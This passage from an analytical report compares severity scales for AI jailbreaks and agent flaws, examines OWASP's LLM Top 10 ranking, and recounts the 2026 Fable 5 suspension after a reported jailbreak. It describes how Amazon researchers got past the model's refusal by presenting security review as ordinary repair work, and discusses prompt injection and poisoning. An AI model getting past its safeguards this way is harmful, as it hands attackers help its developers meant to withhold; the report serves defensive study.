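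Owners can also use the formula to decide what to change. In another example, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5 and raise the result to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. If the owner cut the factor total to 3, for example by removing the assistant's long-term memory and supervising it more closely, the score would fall to 4.4.

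But AIVSS has much the same problem that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found in the older scales. The ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. On AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. The coefficient of variation falls from about 31% to 9%. The spread shrinks because the formula's uplift closes part of the gap between each CVSS score and 10, and low scores have the largest gap. With factors of 6.5, a demonstrated exploit and no mitigation, two flaws that are one point apart on CVSS are only 0.37 points apart on AIVSS.

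OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, so a company with these ten findings would have no way to choose among seven of them. The order hardly changes between CVSS and AIVSS in OWASP's own examples, where only two adjacent findings swap places, apart from ties, although OWASP warns that AIVSS can reorder findings substantially. The scores might spread out more in practice, since OWASP picked serious scenarios and assumed weak defences in all ten.

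### One jailbreak on two scales

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, ranks them with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The formula gives a score from 0 to 10:

> JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works. Fidelity is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects with a fidelity of 0.8, and it scores 6.95.

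Suppose a jailbreak works on 30 of 45 models, including at least one from each of the five vendors, and on four of five subjects, with a fidelity of 90%. One of the subjects is hacking, where the models only explain well-known flaws that any scanner can find.

> 10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 8.6

On CJS, the same jailbreak has a capability gain of zero, so it is CJS-0.

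Suppose a second jailbreak works on one model and one task, and gets the model to find an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use. Even with a fidelity of 95%, its JEF score is only 3.4. On CJS, it gets the top score for capability gain and 0 for breadth, but reviewers can raise its rating as far as CJS-4 because of that one output. A company that used JEF would therefore deal with the first jailbreak before the second, while one that used CJS would do the reverse.

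Part of the disagreement comes from scope. CJS covers only hacking, so it doesn't count anything the first jailbreak reveals about drugs or weapons. But JEF has no term, in any subject, for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. About 70% of the JEF score depends on how widely the technique works, which suits a bounty programme meant to reward general techniques.

0DIN's standard tests also can't measure capability gain, because they compare the model's answer with material the testers already have, such as the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel or a list of the ingredients of an illegal drug. A model gets full marks for repeating this material, and the tests have nothing to compare a new discovery with.

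A JEF score also depends on which models the tester chooses. If the reporter in 0DIN's example had tested only the seven models, from three vendors, on which the jailbreak worked, the score would have been 8.4 instead of 6.95. 0DIN can prevent this by testing every jailbreak on the same models, but a score from anywhere else needs to come with a list of the models that resisted.

### Microsoft's separate treatment of content

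Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI severity classification to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing reports. Microsoft rates a flaw mainly by what it lets an attacker do to other people. For prompt injection, the levels are:

| What the attacker can do | Does the victim have to act? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions in their name | No | Critical |
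| The same | Yes, for example by clicking | Important |
| Only influence what the model writes | Either | Content-related issue, with no severity level |

The same approach applies to poisoning, which is critical if the poisoned model makes decisions about other users or writes content for them, and low in severity if it affects only the attacker. Extracting a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) is out of scope.

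This works well for indirect prompt injection, where the damage depends on what the owner has connected to the model, but less well for jailbreaks. Both invented jailbreaks above only change what the model writes, so Microsoft would assess them separately under its responsible AI principles, and the classification wouldn't rank one above the other.

### A common language with governments

Anthropic drafted CJS mainly because there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss each one in consistent terms. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about the severity of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Officials can also use a jailbreak's CJS level to judge how worried to be without the prompt being revealed to more people.

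*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, appeared shortly before the CJS draft and proposes four similar axes for the US government. Universality is how many requests and subjects a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, with a low rating if people can already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

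The main axis CNAS adds is depth, which matters because a jailbreak that gets one useful answer may fail halfway through a long attack. CJS covers depth only indirectly, through breadth. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, and its proposal is mostly about who does the assessment. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and rate it. The government would then choose a response to match the rating, from a patch to cutting off public access.

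The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three CJS axes. A shared scale would be useful to the members. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that each member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but members find it hard to set and evaluate thresholds for those threats.

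Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, draws lessons from two decades of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. Companies may well use the new scores to prioritize their work, as many did with CVSS, so it matters how well the scales rank findings, including for purposes their designers didn't intend.

### Agreement between raters

A shared severity scale works only if different people give the same jailbreak the same level. Anthropic published its draft without a test of this. If two raters agree on each axis 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across axes, they will agree on all four axes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They will agree on the final level more often, because some differences cancel out and each level covers a range of totals.

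Some of the axes look hard to rate consistently. A rater scoring discoverability has to guess whether criminals already have an unpublished technique. Scoring capability gain requires knowing what every comparable tool can do, and a developer with a large testing team will know more about that than a government official or a customer.

The designers could measure agreement cheaply by giving the same 50 jailbreak reports to a developer, a government team and an independent laboratory. They would need to allow for agreement by chance, which is high if most findings get the same level. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to do this:

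> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of the reports and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. Raters who marked every report "critical" would have 100% raw agreement, but their ratings would be worthless.

### Adding up the ratings

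Ratings on an axis are ordinal, which means that 4 is more than 3 and 3 is more than 2, but the steps may not be equal. Adding them up assumes that a step on one axis is worth a step on any other. Suppose, for illustration, that all four CJS axes run from 0 to 4:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a hard task, kept confidential | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
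| Slight help with many tasks, posted online | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The second jailbreak scores much higher. That could be right, because thousands of people might use it. Adding the points is justified if each point on each axis multiplies the danger by the same amount, since adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. If each point doubles the danger, a five-point lead makes the second jailbreak 2⁵, or 32, times as dangerous as the first. Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, but nobody has checked the axes against real harm.

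The rule about zero makes the total more fragile, because a small disagreement about whether a jailbreak helps slightly or not at all can decide whether it ranks near the top or drops off the list. If a rater gave the second jailbreak a capability gain of 0 instead of 1, it would fall from 11 points to CJS-0. Multiplying capability gain by the other axes would make the score fall more gradually.

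OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the steps between them aren't equal. But the AIVSS formula adds up ten factor ratings whose steps are also unequal. For example, an agent gets one point for being able to rewrite its own code, the same as for taking instructions in plain English.

### Who decides, and in which direction

Reviewers can raise a CJS level but not lower it, so levels that are too high stay that way. Suppose the axes give the right level half the time, one level too low a quarter of the time, and one level too high a quarter of the time. If reviewers correct every level that is too low, three-quarters of the levels will be right and the rest will be too high. Over time the upper levels fill with findings that don't belong there, which makes the truly severe ones harder to pick out.

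The rule still makes sense because developers will often grade flaws in their own products, and a developer with the power to lower a level might use it to avoid bad publicity or an expensive fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers decide when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, that the whole process relies on vendors accepting and rewarding reports.

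But the rule protects only the last step. A developer that wants a low level can still get one by choosing low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough by itself. That score depends on a comparison with existing tools, which leaves room for argument. Suppose the same jailbreak works on two companies' models. If "existing tools" includes other jailbroken models, each company could point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak as zero, even though attackers had neither before. The scale would be harder to manipulate if raters had to name the tool that gives the same result and show that it does.

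CNAS proposes that the government reproduce and rate jailbreaks itself. Government raters would have no product to protect, though they may have their own reasons to call a jailbreak severe. They would also need access to many developers' models. It would be cheaper for the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak to publish their ratings side by side, with reasons, whenever they disagree.

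### Known attacks and the owner's system

None of these scales gives much weight to whether anyone is using the attack. CJS scores how easily attackers could get a technique, but not whether they have used it. JEF scores neither. Red Hat, which rates flaws in the AI models it supplies on a four-point scale, states that a rating won't change if someone later releases an exploit.

AIVSS accounts for whether attackers are using an exploit, but this barely changes the score. OWASP's example of agents that fail to keep proper logs has a CVSS score of 5.3 and factors that add up to 6.5. Its AIVSS score is 8.3 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 8.4 if attackers are using it. OWASP reasons that an attack on an agent is often just text, and that AI can quickly turn a demonstration into a working attack. This explains why attackers could use most published findings, but it doesn't show that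 they do, and the search of GitHub found very few attacks on agents.

| Scale | What it rates | Known attacks count? | Owner's system counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | No | No |
| AIVSS | Flaws in AI agents | Slightly | Yes |
| JEF | Jailbreak techniques on several subjects | No | No |
| Microsoft | Flaws in its AI products | No | Yes |
| CNAS | Jailbreaks reported to the government | No | No |

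A severity scale can defensibly leave out known attacks, since a rating that changed with each newly reported attack would be hard to use in a contract or a bounty programme. CJS and AIVSS are less consistent because they mix severity with guesses about how likely an attack is. Discoverability and ease of weaponization are reasons to expect more attempts, so a company that multiplied a CJS level by its own estimate of attempts per year would count both factors twice.

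The missing information about the owner's system matters most to a company that uses someone else's model. For example, a bank may learn that the model behind its chatbot has a CJS-3 jailbreak. If the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, the bank may lose little, because the main victims would be whoever the attacker hacks with the model's help. An injection that makes the bank's email assistant leak customer records has no CJS level. The bank could rate the injection with Microsoft's questions about whose data the attack reaches and whether the victim has to click.

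OWASP is also drafting a decision tree for agents, based on SSVC, for use alongside AIVSS. SSVC already includes whether attackers are using a flaw as a factor, so the tree could give that factor more influence than the 0.03 it has in the threat multiplier.

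## Whether published findings have changed what gets defended

One sign that published findings distort defence would be companies spending more on defending against a class of attack after a wave of papers about it, even though those attacks have become no more common or harmful. A researcher could look for this in several years of company budgets. Suppose papers on attack X triple in a year while papers on attack Y stay level, and neither attack becomes more common or harmful. If companies then raise spending on defence against X by 40% and against Y by 10%, publication may explain the 30-point difference, but so could a new law about X or a heavily advertised product for defending against it.

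Very little research directly measures whether published findings have changed what companies defend. Surveys mostly ask practitioners what they know, what worries them and which defences they use, and don't ask how much their companies spend defending against each class of attack or what prompted the spending. Many companies may not know how much they spend on each class, since one control, such as limiting what an agent can do, protects against several.

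### Surveys and interviews

The early studies found that organisations did too little to defend their AI systems. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks and respond to them.

Three years later, for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues looked for the reasons by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release or considered doing so, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. Most of the material on such attacks was in research papers, which practitioners found hard to learn from, and people came across the subject by chance if at all. This group hardly read the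 literature, so it can't have misdirected them much.

The missing defences that Mink and colleagues treat as a problem may not have been one for some of the interviewees. Several built models that forecast sales, estimated property values or categorised oil and gas reserves, and it's hard to see who would attack most of these. Others worked with classified military data or bank customers' finances, where a complete lack of monitoring is more worrying. Without an estimate of the risk to each system, a missing defence could be neglect or a sensible decision to spend the money elsewhere.

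*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, is the best evidence on what prompts companies to defend their models. It found that the amount of defence depended on whether an organisation had encountered threats or expected to become a target. Experience of threats is a good reason to spend on defence, but expectations are harder to interpret because they may come from incidents at similar companies or from alarming papers. The survey also found that practitioners' prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they saw the threat, so publications could have had some effect this way.

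A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, how they kept up with security. Seven did so actively, mostly through social media such as X and LinkedIn, and one named research papers. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning the training data was the most likely attack, and only two chose altered inputs. This fits the earlier evidence that practitioners' worries don't simply follow the number of papers on each attack.

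The same survey reports that people with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models (p = 0.017). But the researchers ran six such comparisons on 12 people. The usual correction for six tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

The way researchers ask about risks can also affect the answers. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. The interviewees first named the problems they saw in using language models. The interviewers then showed them five risks they had chosen with two senior AI researchers. The first answers show what staff already worried about, but the later ones may partly reflect researchers' concerns. Researchers can't separate the two with a survey that only gives people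 a list of attacks.

So these studies give no sign that companies over-reacted to published attacks. They show that until about 2023 companies made little effort to defend models, but not whether that was a mistake. They also provide little evidence about companies that now run language-model agents, which face different attacks.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known list of priorities for these newer systems. OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded the latest edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

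Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on expert opinion. For one revision, the project surveyed and interviewed practitioners, whose main concern was data privacy, according to the project's Steve Wilson in Malware News. The 2026 edition, released in August, is the first to check opinion against a large set of incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, says that practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them.

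Votes and incidents both supported second place for the disclosure of sensitive information and a move from sixth place to third for "excessive agency" (giving a model more power than it needs). The two rankings differed sharply on two other entries. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They put misinformation, meaning wrong output that a person or another program acts on, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents. In the final list, prompt injection is first and misinformation is seventh.

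The weights largely decide this. Suppose, for illustration, that both votes and incidents give each risk a score from 0 to 1:

> combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

| | Vote score | Incident score | Combined, OWASP's weights | Combined, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| Misinformation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

With these invented scores, prompt injection is far ahead under OWASP's weights and tied with misinformation under equal weights. If one risk leads another by more than a third of a point in the vote, incident data cannot reverse their order.

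OWASP argues that few successful prompt injections reach a public database because security teams fight these attacks hard, in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). That may be partly true, but the count would also be low if few people tried. If OWASP is right, poorly defended systems should have many more incidents than well-defended ones, which a comparison could test. The searches of GitHub and the web are evidence against OWASP's explanation, because they counted planted instructions whether or not they worked and still found few serious attacks. The count may also be low because people record injections by their results. If hidden instructions make an assistant leak customer records, for example, people may record the incident as a data leak.

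The incident data may also reflect published research. OWASP describes them as real-world incidents, but Invicti reports that they came from public vulnerability databases, so an attack found by a researcher could count as an incident.

Publications have no formal weight in the ranking, but they probably influence it through the voters, many of whom follow security research for a living. Nobody has measured by how much. In July, Resilient Cyber argued that prompt injection's top place in earlier editions was not "driven by theoretical concern", because it reflected the judgement of hundreds of professionals. Incident data published a month later show that professionals can agree about a risk even when few attacks have been recorded. They may still be right to put prompt injection first, since a rare attack can deserve the top place if it could do enough harm.

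Ranking the risks in the wrong order would do little damage if companies followed OWASP's main advice, which is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what the model can do. Those limits reduce the harm from prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation that triggers a wrong action. A company that bought an injection filter in response to the "number one risk" ranking would get much less protection, because a filter for hidden instructions doesn't catch confident wrong answers.

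### Fable 5 goes offline

In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models went offline for nearly three weeks after researchers at Amazon privately reported a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

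Davies of the UK AI Security Institute had already announced on 9 June that its testers had got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days of work, they had sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was initially unclear whether this finding or Amazon's had prompted the government to act.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave its report to administration officials on Thursday 11 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

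On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

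The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company it needs a licence.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation the next day, which Tom's Hardware covers in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted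 cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that any jailbreak of a cyberweapon's guardrails had to be serious. Another official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

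If the jailbreak had a real chance of giving attackers a dangerous new ability, a short pause could do less harm than waiting for a full analysis, even if nobody knew exactly how bad the jailbreak was. But the case for pausing is weaker if the pause lasts for weeks, if defenders lose the model too, or if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic made the last of these points on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

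Several points remain in dispute:

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, according to Sacks | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat, according to a company source |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Serious, because it got past the guardrails on a cyberweapon | Minor, because other models could do the same |
| Had a China-linked group used it? | Officials suspected so, according to unnamed sources | The White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak |
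| What was the order based on? | The government's own assessment of the risks | Apparently Amazon's report |

Semafor, which reported the suspicion about China, couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. If the government's assessment contained evidence beyond Amazon's report, that evidence might justify an order that the report alone would not.

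Some critics suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute.

### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

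Moussouris considers this routine defensive work that any useful model must be able to do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter against the controls, signed by dozens of security experts. Their support is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

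The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the risks they "now presented" (quoted by Fox Business). Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report malicious use, consult officials about future launches and look for weaknesses in its own security, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Weekly Inference*.

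Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in the company's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

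Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result agrees with what Moussouris concluded from the report. Amazon's demonstration probably gave attackers nothing new, so it would score zero on Anthropic's later CJS scale. However, the tests don't show the most that the technique could have achieved. Known and planted flaws can be fairly easy to find, and a weak model may match a strong one on easy tasks. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on difficult, unknown flaws and compare the results with what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

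Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. So the filter seems to do little to stop attackers while making Fable 5 less useful to programmers. It is hard to justify as protection against attacks, but it makes more sense as part of getting the model back on the market.

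If Anthropic's account is right, this is a clear case of a finding diverting effort from the defenses that the risk of attack justified. But the cause was a single private report, and the number of published jailbreaks seems to have played no part. The shortage of public information was probably a bigger problem, since very few people could check how serious the finding was. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS noted that the finding's severity was still contested.

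### Other explanations for misdirected effort

Regulation can misdirect effort even when publications play no part. The old US directives that set deadlines by severity score did this, and Resilient Cyber reports that much of the private sector also worked from those scores. Regulation may also explain some of the neglect of attacks on models. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed learned what their projects, compliance rules and training required, which almost never included such attacks.

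Customers' security questionnaires could have a similar effect. A supplier that has to tell every customer how it stops prompt injection will want a good answer, even if nobody has ever attacked it. This is plausible, but it's an argument from incentives. Testing it would require suppliers' records of what customers asked and what the suppliers bought in response.

Security vendors have a reason to influence budgets. Ten days after OWASP published its list, Meiri (2026) explained it in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article on the website of the vendor Akamai that also presented the company's AI firewall. A customer might buy the firewall because of the list, the sales pitch or a real need, and sales figures alone wouldn't show which.

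A lack of staff and organisation is the explanation that best fits the survey evidence. Mink and colleagues found that companies often hadn't made anyone clearly responsible for defending models, that machine learning and security teams hardly talked to each other, and that few defences were ready for use in products. A company like that will spend too little on defending against every class of attack, whatever researchers publish. It would need to give someone the job and the time to do it. Publishing fewer papers wouldn't help, even though the result looks like fatigue.

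These explanations can also combine with publication. A paper may persuade an OWASP voter, the vote may move an attack up the list, and a customer may copy the list into a questionnaire. The supplier would then truthfully say in a survey that it spent the money because customers asked.

The timing of spending would help to separate the causes. A jump just before a legal deadline suggests that regulation caused it, while one when contracts come up for renewal suggests customer demand. The best evidence for distortion would be a rise in spending, soon after a wave of papers, at companies that faced no new rule, customer demand, sales campaign or increase in attacks.

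## When to defend against an attack not yet seen in use

A company that ranks attacks by past exploitation will have no defence ready when criminals take up a new one. The argument for acting sooner has four premises:

1. Researchers demonstrate attacks before criminals use them.
2. Attackers adapt, so they will take up new attacks that work.
3. Defences take time to build.
4. A rare attack may cause most of the total loss.

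If all four are true, published findings are an early warning, and a defender who waits for the first victims will act too late to prevent the attacks that matter most.

### How well the premises hold

Attackers sometimes use a technique before researchers demonstrate it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the software flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 23.43% were under attack by the day their CVE records were published. Phishers also began blurring logos without learning the technique from research papers. When a demonstration does come first, attackers usually ignore it, since VulnCheck has evidence of attacks on only about 1.4% of published flaws.

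A demonstration is a better warning if it comes with a working tool. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to break into systems. Developers designed these frameworks for authorised security tests, but criminals and state-backed groups now use them too.

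Attackers mostly adapt by switching to whatever is easy. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the break-ins that Google's incident response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Email filters had improved, so criminals telephoned people instead. Mandiant still traces the vast majority of break-ins to basic human and organisational failures. A newly published attack should therefore worry a defender more if it is easier than what criminals already do, or if a new control has just blocked their usual method.

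Some defences take much longer to put in place than others. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use. An owner often needs only minutes to remove an AI agent's permission to send email.

Let L be the time a defence takes to build, G the gap between publication and first use, and D the delay before the defender hears about that use. Someone who starts at publication is exposed for L − G days, or not at all if G is longer than L. Someone who waits for news of an attack is exposed for L + D days. The difference is

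> days of exposure avoided by starting at publication = min(L, G) + D

Suppose a defense takes 87 days to put in place, and the defender takes 10 days to notice an attack in use. Waiting to notice the attack before starting work leaves 97 days of exposure. If attackers take three years to adopt the attack, starting at publication avoids all 97 days. If they take three days, it avoids only 13. When attackers move that fast, reacting to each new publication doesn't help much, and the defender needs to put defenses in place faster or have general protections ready before anyone publishes.

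Whether a rare attack could cause most of the loss depends on what the system can do. That possibility alone would justify defending against any catastrophic attack someone can imagine, so a defender also needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the attack is.

### Hidden instructions and altered road signs

In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection against applications built on language models, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Attackers and pranksters began using it fairly soon afterwards. Khodayari and colleagues compared affected web pages with copies from about October 2024, where they could, and found that most already contained an injection by then. Many of these injections were pranks or attempts to keep AI away, and attempts to steal data were still very rare a year later. A company that bought an expensive defence in 2023 would have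 had few serious attacks to stop, whereas giving its first agents fewer permissions would have cost little and avoided a later redesign.

In 2017, a team that included Kevin Eykholt demonstrated the altered stop sign attack with a few stickers. Nine years later, no case of someone altering a sign this way to cause harm seems to have been publicly documented. The record may be incomplete, since an investigator who found stickers on a sign after a crash might well blame ordinary vandalism. But if criminals had found the attack useful, some evidence of it would probably have appeared by now.

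| | Indirect prompt injection | Altered road signs |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | A job interview, a recommendation or a stolen password | Nothing, for most people |
| What it takes | Typing a few sentences | Making stickers that fool an unknown model from several angles, and putting them up in public |
| What it reaches | Any AI assistant that reads the page | Passing cars that rely on a camera to read the sign |

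Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of altering it to fool their vision systems, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. Prompt injection has no such obvious substitute, because an outsider usually has no other way to give instructions to someone else's assistant.

Wide deployment attracts attackers because it gives them more targets. In 2017 few cars acted on road signs by themselves, but AI products are now common enough to attract ordinary criminals. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in such products. Attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal login details and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

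Two histories are too few to prove that profit, ease and deployment decide whether criminals adopt an attack. All three gave malware authors reason to copy the trick that got Cylance to classify malware as harmless, yet the best-known case of it is still a researchers' exercise. So these features should raise or lower an estimate of how likely criminals are to adopt an attack, but they can't replace that estimate.

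### From disclosure to exploitation

Several organisations measure how soon attackers use a flaw in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures, and Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) gives Rapid7's.

| Who measured | What they measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
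| Google | Average time from patch to first use | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE record to known use | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Share in use by the day of the CVE record | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Average time from disclosure to first use, serious flaws only | Not given | 3 days in the third quarter of 2026 |

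A negative number means that attackers started using the flaw before a patch existed. A few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed could pull Google's average well below zero, so the average doesn't describe a typical flaw.

VulnCheck's median may have fallen partly because the number of CVEs was growing fast, which gave attackers more new flaws to choose from. VulnCheck measures how old flaws are when it learns of their use, so more use of new flaws would lower the median. Garrity also found that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have risen if attackers were getting much faster in general.

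All these figures leave out flaws that nobody exploits. Rapid7's three days is the average delay for 43 serious flaws that attackers exploited, 34 of which required neither a login nor any action by a user. Attackers can exploit flaws like that very quickly. Greig reports that after BeyondTrust's flaw became public in February, one group was using it within four days and five more within seven.

Nobody has published a comparable series for attacks on AI models. The two histories suggest a gap of less than two years for prompt injection and more than nine for road signs, which is too wide a range to plan with.

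### AI as a way to close the gap

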